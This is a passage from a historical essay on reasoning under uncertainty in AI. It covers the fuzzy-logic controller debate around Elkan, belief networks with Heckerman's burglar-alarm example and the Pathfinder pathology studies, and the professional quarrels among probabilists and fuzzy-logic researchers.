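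The boiler example supports Elkan on the choice of operator. If the controller multiplies the two degrees in each rule instead of taking the lower one, the cut in heat changes from 24 per cent to 23, and an engineer who preferred 24 could restore it by slightly moving the curve for "large cut". The choice of rule for "and" therefore made little difference to a controller, because tuning could correct the error. Tuning cannot correct a diagnostic program in this way when a new combination of symptoms appears.

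Berenji replied that Elkan had reversed cause and effect, and that controllers need few rules because each fuzzy condition covers a wide range of readings and the controller interpolates between them. Mamdani similarly explained that changing a setting on a PID controller alters its response everywhere, while changing a fuzzy rule alters it only in one region, and that the overlap between fuzzy sets keeps the response smooth at the region's edges.

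Berenji and Mamdani were right that graded conditions matter, and Elkan agreed that interpolation was an important advantage. They still disagreed about how much of the credit belonged to fuzzy theory. Fuzzy sets deserve some of it, because their membership functions do the interpolating. But the Takagi–Sugeno method needs only those functions and an average, not vague truth values, fuzzy quantifiers or syllogisms.

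Mamdani did not think a successful controller could prove a theory of reasoning, because engineers add whatever a product needs, such as the final averaging step. Similarly, logic circuits do not prove that George Boole was right about the laws of thought. Chandrasekaran made the same point about AI in general, arguing that one program's success would not by itself vindicate methods such as MYCIN's certainty factors or belief networks.

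Zadeh's reply best explains why controllers did so much better than expert systems. A controller has to handle only imprecision, because its sensors measure the pressure and its rules describe that pressure in vague words. An expert system must also handle uncertainty about facts that nobody has observed, such as which organism is infecting a patient. Zadeh admitted that fuzzy logic had not fully solved this second problem. Conclusions drawn from vague probabilities could be too vague to be useful, and calculating them exactly could take a lot of computation.

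Elkan predicted that larger controllers would meet the same difficulties as other large rule-based programs. One reason is that the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input has five fuzzy values and there is a rule for every combination, two inputs need 25 rules, three need 125 and six need 15,625. Berenji pointed to controllers that avoided this growth by working in levels, including one for a helicopter and one that balanced a three-jointed pendulum upright. With six inputs, three small controllers could each handle two and pass their results to a fourth, for a total of 200 rules. But the conclusions of some rules are then the premises of others, so an engineer who sees a bad adjustment has to find out which level caused it.

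## Belief networks and the representation of uncertainty since

The main practical objection to using probability in diagnostic programs was the number of probabilities required. A full joint distribution takes far too many, and "Idiot's Bayes" avoids most of them only by assuming that all findings are independent given the disease. In the 1980s belief networks gave builders an option between these extremes. The expert draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and supplies probabilities only for these influences.

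### Twelve numbers instead of 63

Heckerman explains the method with a story about Mr Holmes, whose neighbours, Dr Watson and Mrs Gibbons, may telephone to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Watson is a practical joker and Gibbons is more reliable. An earthquake can also set off the alarm, and the radio would probably report one. The story has six yes-or-no variables, and twelve probabilities are enough to describe Holmes's beliefs about them.

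| Variable | Direct influences | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | None | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | None | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | Burglary, earthquake | 0.96 with both, 0.95 with a burglary alone, 0.2 with an earthquake alone, 0.01 with neither |
| Newscast | Earthquake | 0.9 with an earthquake, 0.0002 without |
| Watson's call | Alarm | 0.8 with the alarm, 0.4 without |
| Gibbons's call | Alarm | 0.4 with the alarm, 0.04 without |

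The graph has no arrow from burglary to Watson's call. Holmes believes that a burglary affects Watson only through the alarm, so once he knows whether the alarm sounded, the burglary makes no further difference to the chance of a call. With the initials of the six variables, the joint distribution is

P(B, E, A, N, W, G) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A given B, E) × P(N given E) × P(W given A) × P(G given A)

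For example, the probability of a burglary, no earthquake, an alarm, no newscast and both calls is 0.0001 × 0.9997 × 0.95 × 0.9998 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.00003.

We can write any joint distribution as a product of this kind if we let each variable depend on all the earlier ones. For six variables that takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 numbers. The network drops the earlier variables that make no direct difference, which leaves 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12. The reduction is greater in larger networks. A network of twenty yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct influences, needs at most 160 numbers instead of about a million.

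The product form also prevents the contradictions that arose in PROSPECTOR, where an expert gave four numbers although any three determined the fourth. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, pointed out that if the expert gives one probability for each combination of direct influences, the numbers are always consistent. He also thought that people judge whether one thing depends on another far more easily than they estimate a probability, so drawing the graph is easier than supplying the numbers.

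Builders of belief networks usually draw the arrows from cause to effect, whereas MYCIN's rules ran from evidence to hypothesis. Doctors tend to be more comfortable estimating how often a disease causes a symptom than how likely the disease is given the symptom. The first figure is also more stable, because it does not change with how common the disease is.

### Explaining away

By Holmes's probabilities, 100 million nights at his house would include 10,000 with a burglary and 30,000 with an earthquake. The alarm would sound on about 1,015,000 nights, nearly all of them false alarms, and 9,500 of the nights when it sounded would have a burglary. Hearing the alarm therefore raises the probability of a burglary from 0.0001 to about 0.009.

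Suppose Holmes then learns that there has been an earthquake. The alarm sounds on about 6,000 of the earthquake nights, and only three of those also have a burglary, so the probability of a burglary falls to 0.0005. This effect is called "explaining away" because the earthquake accounts for the alarm, which is then no longer much of a reason to suspect a burglar. If Holmes did not know about the alarm, learning of the earthquake would not change the probability of a burglary.

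When a newscast reports an earthquake that could have set off Holmes's alarm, a program with certainty factors wrongly raises the certainty of a burglary. In Heckerman's version of the example, Watson's call supports the alarm with a certainty factor of 0.5 and Gibbons's call with 0.9. The alarm supports a burglary with 0.99, the newscast supports an earthquake with 0.9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm with 0.95. After both calls, MYCIN's arithmetic gives the alarm 0.95 and the burglary 0.94. The newscast then adds support for the alarm, which raises the burglary to 0.99, although the earthquake is an innocent explanation that should lower it.

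A builder might replace the rule "if earthquake, then alarm" with "if earthquake, then burglary" and give the new rule a CF of −0.7. The next table compares both sets of rules with the network. Its third column shows the network's answers as certainty factors, converted with Heckerman's likelihood-ratio formula.

| What Holmes hears | Probability of burglary (network) | The same as a CF | CF from the first rules | CF with the replacement rule |
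|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newscast only | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.70 |
| Both calls | 0.0016 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and newscast | 0.0006 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The replacement rule comes close to the network's result when the neighbours have called, but it also makes the newscast count against a burglary when nobody has called. A rule has only one CF, and to match the network it would have to be 0 before the calls and about −0.63 after them.

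Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), traced the problem to modularity. A logical rule such as "if two lines are parallel, they never meet" stays valid whatever else we learn, but the strength of an uncertain rule may depend on what else we know and on how we came to believe its premise. Their second example has three jars: one holds a black and a white jelly bean, another holds two white beans, and the third holds two black beans. Someone picks a jar at random and draws beans from it, putting each one back. If the first bean is black, the probability that the jar is the mixed one stays at one third, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a CF of 0. If the first bean is white and the second is black, the jar must be the mixed one, so the same rule should have a CF of 1.

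Rules can still give the right answers if the builder writes one for each combination of evidence. For a simpler version of the story, with one neighbour, Heckerman and Horvitz wrote four rules about burglary: one for a call with a newscast (0.1), one for a call without (0.8), and two for no call. Every further yes-or-no clue doubles the number of rules. If Holmes remembers that it is 1 April and that he played a trick on this neighbour last year, he needs eight rules. In the network, he only needs to add a variable for April Fools' Day and new probabilities for the phone call.

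So rules with certainty factors can represent the alarm only by giving up the advantage MYCIN's doctors had liked, that anyone could add a rule without considering the others. Belief networks are not fully modular either, because the expert has to consider burglary and earthquake together when giving the probabilities of the alarm, but the expert has to do this only for the direct influences on one variable at a time.

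### Messages, clusters and noisy-OR

A small network also has to give answers quickly. We can find the probability of a burglary given the calls and the newscast by adding up the joint probabilities of every case that fits, but the number of cases doubles with each unobserved variable. Pearl's method avoids this sum by having each variable exchange messages with its neighbours in the graph.

Pearl's example is a murder trial with three suspects. The killer has a probability of 0.8 of being the last person to have held the weapon, and each of the other two has a probability of 0.1. The other testimony gives the suspects probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of having held it last. A laboratory then reports how well the fingerprints fit each suspect, with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying each suspect's probability by the score gives 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, and dividing by their total gives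 updated probabilities of 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07.

The program must also work out how the laboratory's evidence bears on who the killer is. If the first suspect is the killer, the expected fit is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75. For the second and third suspects it is 0.61 and 0.54. The program passes these three numbers on as the message. They are closer together than the laboratory's figures because the killer may not have been the last to hold the weapon.

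Messages travel in both directions, which could easily produce circular reasoning. A stronger belief in a disease makes its symptoms more likely, which could then strengthen the belief in the disease. Pearl prevented this by storing the support from each neighbour separately, so that no variable sends evidence back to the neighbour that supplied it. The messages settle in time proportional to the longest path in the graph, and the resulting beliefs are exact.

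The method is exact only if there is a single path between any two variables. Holmes's network meets this condition, but many medical networks do not, since two diseases may share two symptoms. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures* (1988) gave an exact algorithm for networks with several paths between variables. The program first links, or "marries", any two variables that directly influence the same third one, and then ignores the direction of the arrows. Next it "fills in" the graph, adding links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. The graph then divides into clusters in which every variable is linked to every other, and the program passes tables of numbers between clusters that overlap.

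In Holmes's network the program links burglary and earthquake. This gives one cluster of burglary, earthquake and alarm, with eight combinations, and three pairs with four combinations each, so the program works with 20 entries instead of 64. Fellow statisticians received Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's proposal warmly. F. P. Kelly, who opened the *Discussion of the Paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter*, thought the best argument for probability would be to show that it could be made to work, and noted that the algorithm is practical only while the clusters stay small.

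Variables with many causes remained a problem for the expert, who would have to supply 1,024 probabilities for a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes. The noisy-OR model reduces these to about ten by assuming that each cause can produce the effect by itself and that the causes fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that one disease causes fever with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5. A patient with both has no fever only if both fail to cause it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the probability of fever is 0.9. MYCIN used the same arithmetic, x + y(1 − x), to combine evidence for a hypothesis rather than causes of an effect.

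*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993) showed that the direction matters a great deal. Heckerman and Shwe used a medical knowledge base of 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, with 40,000 links between them, to build three models with the same underlying probabilities: a noisy-OR network, an "Idiot's Bayes" model that allowed only one disease per patient, and a model equivalent to MYCIN's way of combining evidence. They ran each on 20 difficult published cases in which an autopsy or similar investigation had established the patient's disorders.

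The noisy-OR network agreed best with the true diagnoses overall. In the first case, a patient with four disorders, it gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. The one-disease model gave none, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. The model equivalent to MYCIN's gave 43 diseases a probability above 0.5, because it scored each disease separately, so every finding supported all the diseases that might cause it. The same fault makes the earthquake count as evidence of a burglar. However, the noisy-OR network ranked the true diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th in three of the cases.

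### Pathfinder

Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that by the mid-1980s the remaining criticism of probability was that nobody had built a successful expert system with it. Heckerman, Horvitz and the pathologist Bharat Nathwani tried to answer this with Pathfinder, a program to help hospital pathologists identify lymph node diseases from microscope slides. A pathologist enters features such as cell size, and the program returns a list of diseases with probabilities and suggests what to look for next.

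The first version of Pathfinder used a scoring method that the group had devised, inspired by Dempster–Shafer theory, rather than probability. The group later replaced it with Bayes' theorem without telling Nathwani, who ran several cases and exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman then tested this impression in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). A trainee pathologist recorded the features of 26 cases, two of which Heckerman later dropped because their features were confusing. Three methods calculated beliefs from the same probabilities, which Nathwani had supplied: "Idiot's Bayes", multiplying likelihood ratios (equivalent to MYCIN's method), and the old Dempster–Shafer variant. Nathwani rated each result from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it.

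Heckerman also measured how much the errors would matter to a patient. Nathwani judged how bad each combination of disease and diagnosis would be in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. Mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection is often fatal, but mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease leads only to a few weeks of needless antibiotics. A method's loss is how much more harm its diagnosis would be expected to do than the best diagnosis, judged by Nathwani's own probabilities.

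A second study, *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991), compared "Idiot's Bayes" with a belief network on 53 new cases.

| Study | Method | Average rating | Best diagnosis | Average loss (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Idiot's Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| 1988 | Likelihood ratios | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| 1988 | Dempster–Shafer variant | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |
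| 1991 | Idiot's Bayes | 7.99 | 47 of 53 | 340 |
| 1991 | Belief network | 8.94 | 50 of 53 | 16 |

The rating of 0.03 is weak evidence about Dempster–Shafer theory. Heckerman described the method tested as the work of novices, and it could not count any finding against a disease, even one that ruled the disease out.

The comparison with likelihood ratios is more informative because it shows the practical effect of that method's independence assumptions, which Johnson's theorem had shown can't hold when many findings bear on many diseases. Suppose that three diseases are equally probable and that each of ten findings has probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 under them. "Idiot's Bayes" gives the first disease a probability of 0.95. The likelihood-ratio method gives it 0.57, since every finding also counts in favour of the second disease. Overall, Nathwani preferred the sharper answers of "Idiot's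 Bayes", although the two methods led to equally good diagnoses, but preferred the likelihood ratios in five of the 24 cases, apparently because "Idiot's Bayes" had counted related findings twice and become too confident.

The belief network in the 1991 study removed that double counting. It covered more than 60 diseases and 100 features, and the expert had to judge which features depended on which. It needed 74,854 probabilities, compared with 16,620 for the simpler model, but Nathwani supplied only 13,736 of them. The rest came from a technique called partitions, in which the expert groups the diseases that affect a feature in the same way and gives one set of numbers for each group. The network took about 85 hours to build, and the simpler model took 48.

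The network's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points in twelve cases and lower by that margin in three. The dependencies helped in eight of the twelve, but the pathologist had observed features that depended on one another in only three of those eight. In the other five, the network helped because its questions were easier to answer. Nathwani gave better probabilities for the colour of certain cells when the question specified the type of cell than when he had to average over all types.

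Nathwani had supplied the probabilities, the ratings and the standard for the best diagnosis, so the figures measure how well each method reproduced one expert's judgement. That is a fair way to compare methods that all start from the same numbers, but it gives weaker support to the conclusion that the network was at least as good as the expert, since a test against the expert's own opinion can't show the program beating the expert. The difference in losses also came from a few cases, and a statistical test gave an 8 per cent probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance. Still, Pathfinder answered the old objection by showing that a large probabilistic program was possible. Its builders finished the network in about two working weeks, and a commercial version, Intellipath, went to practising pathologists.

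In their 1992 review of certainty factors, Heckerman and Shortliffe concluded that belief networks resemble the older model but have a firm basis in probability theory and overcome many of that model's limitations. Both are graphs with numbers on local connections, but the builder of a network chooses which independence assumptions to make, while the builder of a rule base accepts those in the combining formulas, often without knowing it.

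### Where networks fall short

Gregory Cooper, who with Clancey had tested the precision of MYCIN's certainty factors, proved in 1990 that exact calculation in arbitrary belief networks is NP-hard. The computing time of every known exact algorithm therefore grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case, as *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains. Exact calculation remains fast for special kinds of network, such as Pearl's trees. For others, programs use approximations. Heckerman and Shwe knew of no practical exact method for their 20 cases, so they estimated the noisy-OR probabilities using 70,000 to 100,000 random samples per case, which took up to three hours.

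Someone also has to supply a network's probabilities. In the discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, the statistician Frank Critchley counted 1,161 independent probabilities in a network of 25 variables for diagnosing disorders of a single muscle. He expected the larger networks its builders had in mind to need 100,000 or a million. Nobody could know so many numbers precisely, yet the program would report an answer such as 0.78653, and few users would question it. A. R. Thatcher suggested doing without experts by looking up past patients who matched the new one and counting how many had the disease. This works for a few findings, but twenty yes-or-no findings have about a million combinations, and most patients will have no match. A network needs less data because each of its probabilities concerns only a few variables.

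The third limit concerns vagueness. The possible values of each variable in a network must exclude one another and cover every case. A temperature in degrees meets this requirement, but "the fever is high" does not, because some temperatures are borderline. A builder can set a threshold or, following Cheeseman, add a variable for whether a doctor would call the fever high, with a probability for each temperature. On Zadeh's view of vagueness, neither option represents the vague statement.

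### Learned probabilities and words of likelihood

Statistical methods can now estimate a network's probabilities from data, and often its arrows too, which removes much of the work that Nathwani did by hand. Language models, the best-known learned probabilistic models today, do not use a graph. They assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, given all the text before it. Every variable therefore depends on all the earlier ones, as in the full product that took 63 numbers for Holmes's six variables. A table of these probabilities would be too large to store, so a neural network computes them instead, and nobody states which variables are independent.

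The probability a language model gives a sentence depends partly on its wording, so it does not measure how likely the sentence is to be true. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France has Paris as its capital" are equally true, but a model will give them different probabilities. Readers therefore depend on what the model writes about its own certainty, in a number such as 75 per cent or in words such as "likely" and "almost certain". Zadeh asked what range of probabilities "likely" covers in experts' rules, and the same question applies to a model's use of the word.

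Researchers can compare a model's words with its numerical probabilities, and compare both with how often the model is right. The two tests may give different results. Suppose that a model labels 200 answers "likely", gives them an average probability of 0.75 when prompted for a figure, and gets 120 right. Its words and numbers agree, since most people would accept "likely" for 0.75, but both overstate its reliability because only 60 per cent of the answers were correct. On the curve used earlier, 0.75 fits "likely" to degree 0.75 and 0.6 does not fit at all. The second test also needs answers that are definitely right or wrong, which rules out vague ones such as "Mary is young".

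## How the dispute was conducted

The people who argued over certainty factors, probability and fuzzy logic came from different fields, each with its own journals and meetings. Zadeh was an electrical engineer at Berkeley, MYCIN's builders were doctors and computer scientists at Stanford, PROSPECTOR's designers worked at SRI International, and Lindley was a statistician. Much of the argument was polite, but some critics were openly hostile to fuzzy logic within a decade of its invention.

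### An engineer changes subject

Zadeh, who later criticized the use of probability in expert systems, completed his doctorate in 1949 and taught circuit theory at Columbia University. Seising (2011), in *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages*, describes an article on "thinking machines" that Zadeh wrote for a student magazine there in 1950. In it he imagined a computer that had replaced the university's admissions office by 1964 and chose students by probabilities and sharp thresholds. The computer accepted applicants with more than a 60 per cent chance of earning a degree and rejected those with more than a 20 per cent chance of failing the first year, although an applicant could meet both conditions.

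Over the next fifteen years Zadeh became a leading theorist of electrical and control systems. He thought of fuzzy sets in July 1964, while alone in his parents' New York apartment. He expected economists, psychologists and linguists to adopt the idea, and was surprised when engineers did instead.

Gaines and Shaw recall that many people were shocked when Zadeh left a successful line of research for fuzzy sets. The harshest response they quote came from Rudolf Kalman, a leading figure in Zadeh's own field of control theory, who said in a discussion published in 1974 that Zadeh's proposals could be "severely, ferociously, even brutally criticized" on technical grounds. Kalman suggested that America's permissive political climate had encouraged Zadeh's enthusiasm. Michael Arbib, reviewing a book on fuzzy sets in 1977, asked what would have happened if Newton had rejected the concept of mass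 and given every object a "degree of heaviness" between 0 and 1.

These attacks did not slow research on fuzzy sets. Gaines and Shaw count two papers on the subject in 1965 and more than 227 in 1975, growth of about 60 per cent a year, and they expected output to level off at around 300 papers a year. At that rate the total would have reached about 6,000 by 1994. Dubois, Prade and Smets put it at more than 10,000 that year, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of publication. Many of these papers appeared in specialist journals such as *Fuzzy Sets and Systems*, which began in 1978. Gaines and Shaw concede that much of the early work had weak foundations, because the referees were as new to the subject as the authors.

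### One shift in thinking

Gaines and Shaw saw the hostility as resistance to a new way of thinking that they believed fuzzy sets and expert systems shared. Engineers had traditionally measured a system, built a mathematical model of it and calculated the best way to control it. This worked well for machines that people had designed to suit the mathematics. Where nature did not suit the model, people changed nature, as farmers do when they simplify an ecology with pesticides and fertilisers. Gaines and Shaw list four problems for which fuzzy sets and expert systems offered a different approach.

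| Problem | Older approach | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| No available model fits the system | Change the world to fit the model | Make the model fit the world |
| The best control needs more precise knowledge than anyone has | Settle for a less efficient but sturdier controller | Include the uncertainty in the model |
| There is too little data to build a model | Leave the task to people | Model the person who does the task |
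| Neither people nor machines can manage alone | Mix the two case by case | Combine them, and have the machine explain its decisions |

The shift that Gaines and Shaw described fits the steam-engine controller and MYCIN well. It also fits Pathfinder, the belief network for lymph node diseases, which modelled an expert, included the uncertainty and left the final decision to a pathologist. The shift was real, but it therefore gave no reason to prefer fuzzy sets to probability. Gaines and Shaw also took controversy as a sign of an important new idea, although bad ideas cause controversy too. In 1985, just as the argument in AI was beginning, they wrote that it was easy to look back and wonder what the fuss had been about.

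### Two meetings in 1985

Not all AI researchers were hostile to fuzzy logic. On 3 August 1984 Ken Laws of SRI wrote to net.ai, an early online discussion group, about Zadeh's new article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In *Expert Systems, Fuzzy Logic, and Fuzzy Batteries*, Laws (1984) called the article excellent and thought it made a good case for fuzzy reasoning as an essential part of expert systems such as MYCIN and PROSPECTOR. The rest of the message quoted an 1884 spoof about generating electricity from cats. One message is weak evidence of general opinion, but it shows that someone at SRI, where PROSPECTOR was developed, could see the program as supporting the case for fuzzy logic.

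The probabilists felt more like outsiders than Zadeh's supporters did. According to Parsons in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, a group who believed that AI researchers were not giving probability a fair hearing organised the first meeting on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985. Most of the field thought probabilistic methods needed too much data and computing for realistic problems, and gave their advocates what Parsons calls a "somewhat frosty reception". The fuzzy set researchers founded the International Fuzzy Systems Association in 1984 and held its first conference in 1985.

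The two camps still read and answered each other. The volume of papers from the probabilists' first meeting, edited by Laveen Kanal and John Lemmer, includes Cheeseman's attack on fuzzy reasoning, Zadeh's argument that probability was not sufficient for AI, and Heckerman's reinterpretation of MYCIN's certainty factors. SRI employed people on every side, including PROSPECTOR's designers, Cheeseman, and Enrique Ruspini, who later defended fuzzy logic against Elkan.

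### Calls for a truce

In a survey of methods for handling uncertainty, Saffiotti recommended choosing the one that suited each problem. *The Knowledge Engineering Review* invited responses. Dominic Clark, who edited them, hoped that this eclectic view might help to settle "an increasingly disruptive argument" (Clark and colleagues).

Zadeh accepted the eclectic view and proposed a way to match methods to problems. In his scheme, Bayesian methods suit problems with definite probabilities and exact categories. Dempster–Shafer theory can also handle some coarse categories, as in "Mary was born in March", which leaves 31 possible days. Problems that involve vague words need fuzzy logic. The scheme favoured fuzzy logic, because Zadeh also held that most of what experts say is vague. The other respondents proposed their own classifications, and Clark concluded that they had not reached a consensus.

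Paul Cohen, another respondent, thought the whole argument addressed the wrong question. Researchers had concentrated on how to update degrees of belief, he argued, but planning, design and robotics also require a program to choose actions under uncertainty. He considered most of the published work on uncertainty irrelevant to the problems AI then faced. John Fox similarly complained that a preoccupation with numbers had distracted researchers from understanding the limits of mathematical theories of decision.

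Cheeseman again defended probability as the right basis for reasoning under uncertainty in his 1988 essay "An Inquiry into Computer Understanding", which *Computational Intelligence* published with replies. Six years later two of Elkan's commentators, deSilva and Attikiouzel, cited the essay as settling the question. They wrote that anyone who wants a machine to reason as people do must build the equations of probability into it.

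### Success in Japan

Japanese engineers had taken up fuzzy logic early. In *Concluding our conversation with the father of fuzzy logic*, an interview by Jack Woehr, Zadeh dates the first Japanese papers to 1968 and a regular study group to 1970. Engineers began work on the Sendai subway in 1979 and ran 300,000 simulations and 2,000 trial journeys before it opened in 1987. Zadeh doubted that any American company would have spent eight years on such a project. A wave of "fuzzy" consumer products followed and peaked in 1990. By then the Japanese government, universities and companies had founded a joint laboratory for fuzzy engineering.

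This success gave researchers in other countries a new way to raise money. The sociologist Claude Rosental interviewed and observed fuzzy logic researchers in France and the United States in the early 1990s. In *Histoire de la logique floue* (1998), he found that they used demonstrations of working machines to win contracts from industry, so they did not have to ask hostile colleagues for funds. At a meeting in Paris in 1991, a controller balanced an upright pendulum while someone filled a glass of water on top of it, and even while live mice ran about on top. Some engineers compared the task to steadying a rocket at take-off. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took videos of such machines to investors in the United States and Japan.

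Different audiences wanted different kinds of proof. One French researcher failed to interest the research director of a large company by describing fuzzy machines, then won him over immediately by mentioning a theorem. Demonstrations were less convincing to sceptics, because a machine's performance also depends on its motors and sensors. A French control engineer who had visited Japan argued that a video camera on show there owed its performance to components unrelated to fuzzy logic.

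### Kahan's challenge

William Kahan, one of Zadeh's most persistent critics, was a fellow professor at Berkeley, known for his work on computer arithmetic. He challenged Zadeh in public at a computing conference in Phoenix on 8 March 1994. *An interview with Lotfi Zadeh, the father of fuzzy logic*, published in the magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, reports that Kahan spoke for three minutes from the audience. He argued that a scientific idea must contain "the germ of a refutation", some test that could prove it wrong, and that fuzzy logic makes no testable claims. The magazine also calls Kahan a "friendly personal gadfly", and the two men sat down together for the interview afterwards.

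Gaines and Shaw had used nearly the same point as a defence, writing that fuzzy set theory cannot be right or wrong because it is mathematics that people test by using it. The same is true of probability theory, so Kahan's objection has little force against the mathematics. But Zadeh also claimed in the interview that fuzzy logic describes how people reason, whereas classical logic prescribes how they should. That claim is testable, and Chandrasekaran doubted it in Elkan and colleagues, citing Willett Kempton's research on how people classify objects such as mugs and cups. Chandrasekaran added that even an accurate description of human reasoning would not be enough to justify copying that reasoning in a machine, since people often reason badly about probability.

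In the interview, Zadeh said that only fuzzy rules could handle driving across an intersection, because nobody can state exactly how hard to brake at each speed and distance. Kahan replied that a designer could measure what a driver perceives and build a car that did not use words such as "very" and "somewhat". He proposed testing a robot car against human drivers to settle the matter. Driverless taxis that rely heavily on models that learn from data now cross city intersections, so Zadeh was wrong to think that only fuzzy rules would work, but Kahan's hand-built calculations were not enough on their own either.

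Both men made concessions in the same conversation. Kahan said that trying fuzzy logic might do little harm in games, where no design method is sure to be best. Zadeh said that fuzzy logic, neural networks and probability each suited different problems and that none was superior in general. He also admitted that fuzzy logic could not have produced a recent program that learned championship backgammon by playing, because fuzzy logic cannot learn from scratch on its own.

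### Kosko and the barber

By the early 1990s fuzzy logic researchers were also arguing among themselves, mainly over Bart Kosko of the University of Southern California. Rosental heard from several people that Kosko's textbook had sold more copies in the United States than all other books on fuzzy logic combined. In a 1990 article that contrasted fuzziness with probability, Kosko claimed to solve Bertrand Russell's paradox of the barber, who shaves exactly those men in a town who do not shave themselves.

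Kosko used the paradox of the barber who shaves all and only the men who do not shave themselves. If the barber shaves himself, then he does not, and if he does not, then he does. Kosko argued that "The barber shaves himself" and its negation are therefore equivalent and must have the same degree of truth. If that degree is t, then t = 1 − t, so t is 0.5. He concluded that two-valued logic is contradictory and that fuzzy logic describes the world realistically. He attributed resistance to fuzzy logic to a Western habit of thought going back to Aristotle, which he expected Eastern thought to overtake.

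A well-known fuzzy logic researcher told Rosental that the fuzzy solution to the barber paradox was a trick, and set its refutation as an exercise in a new textbook. The paradox returns if, for example, the barber *completely* shaves exactly those men who do not completely shave themselves. If he shaves himself to a degree below 1, that degree must be 1, and if the degree is 1, it must be below 1, so no value works. The usual, simpler solution is that no such barber can exist.

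The organisers of a large conference on fuzzy logic feared that Kosko would discredit all of them during what they called a "cold war" with other branches of AI over the same research money. So they gave him a topic that had little to do with defining the field, and in the corridors they encouraged other academics to denounce his errors openly.

### The quarrel over Elkan's paper

Charles Elkan, then an assistant professor trained in classical logic, became interested in fuzzy logic after reading a popular magazine article. Sismondo (2009), reviewing Rosental's book *Weaving Self-Evidence*, recounts that Elkan first submitted his theorem to a conference on fuzzy logic, which quickly rejected it as plainly flawed. The main American AI conference, AAAI, accepted the paper in 1993 and gave it an honourable mention. According to Rosental, the paper took its account of fuzzy logic from Kosko's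 1990 article, so the organisers' concerns had some basis.

The communities that reached opposite verdicts had different expectations. Specialists in fuzzy logic saw that the theorem assumed a classical law they had long since rejected. The reviewers at the AI conference may have cared more about the paper's other argument, that fuzzy controllers succeeded for reasons unrelated to fuzzy logic.

A debate began at once in an online discussion group on fuzzy logic. Many participants thought the proof was wrong, but they disagreed about where the error was. Most of them eventually agreed that Elkan had wrongly relied on the law of excluded middle. Sismondo attributes this agreement to some participants' status, confident assertions and skill as teachers. The view lasted because the objection is correct, though these factors may explain how quickly it spread.

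Elkan answered his critics one by one and revised the paper. In the 1994 version he named the equivalence on which the theorem depends and wrote that fuzzy logic collapses "under an apparently reasonable condition". Most critics could accept the theorem in this form as a warning against one particular mistake, while Elkan could still regard it as evidence that fuzzy logic was unsafe for long chains of reasoning. In *Certifying Knowledge* (2003), Rosental concludes that the debate ended without a simple victory for either side, partly because Elkan's replies allowed several interpretations.

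The theorem was never in much doubt, because a few lines of algebra prove it from its assumptions. People disagreed about whether it was a theorem about fuzzy logic. That depends on what the name "fuzzy logic" covers, and social influence can affect the answer much more than it can affect the algebra.

A review of *Weaving Self-Evidence* in *Times Higher Education* (2009) contrasts the online debate, which mixed personal and technical comments, with the "sanitised" version in print, though that was still fairly rude. In the August 1994 forum in *IEEE Expert*, Hamid Berenji wrote that Elkan had "finally" realised that his "alleged 'new discovery'" was old. DeSilva and Attikiouzel made fun of fuzzy logic with an imaginary Turing test, which they admitted was something of a caricature. Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that Elkan seemed not to have heard of possibility theory, although his references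 included Dubois and Prade's own introduction to it. Chandrasekaran, by contrast, praised Elkan for arguing "in a nonpolemical way", and Zadeh's reply was courteous and conceded several points.

### Why the argument became bitter

The word "fuzzy" made ridicule easier, and Kahan opened his part of the interview by asking what the difference was between fuzzy logic and fuzzy thinking. But the objections would have arisen under any name, since Cheeseman also attacked certainty factors and Dempster–Shafer theory, which have sober names. Honda avoided the word in its brochures, and Elkan describes a 1991 talk on Matsushita's camcorder that never mentioned the fuzzy logic inside it. Japanese companies also printed the word on their products to sell them.

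Separate journals and conferences did more harm, because they left each side poorly informed about the other. MYCIN's builders did not at first know of fuzzy sets, and Elkan proved a theorem similar to one Dubois and Prade had already published. DeSilva and Attikiouzel wrote that supporters of fuzzy logic seemed unaware of Cox's theorem, although Dubois and Prade had disputed its assumptions in print in 1988. Still, ignorance of another field cannot explain Kalman's opposition, since he worked in the same field as Zadeh.

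Competition for money is well documented for the early 1990s. Rosental heard about it directly from researchers, and Sismondo reports that Elkan's critics put so much effort into answering him because they feared for the funding of their projects. Competition for money is a weaker explanation for the 1970s and early 1980s, when fuzzy logic researchers had few industrial contracts to protect.

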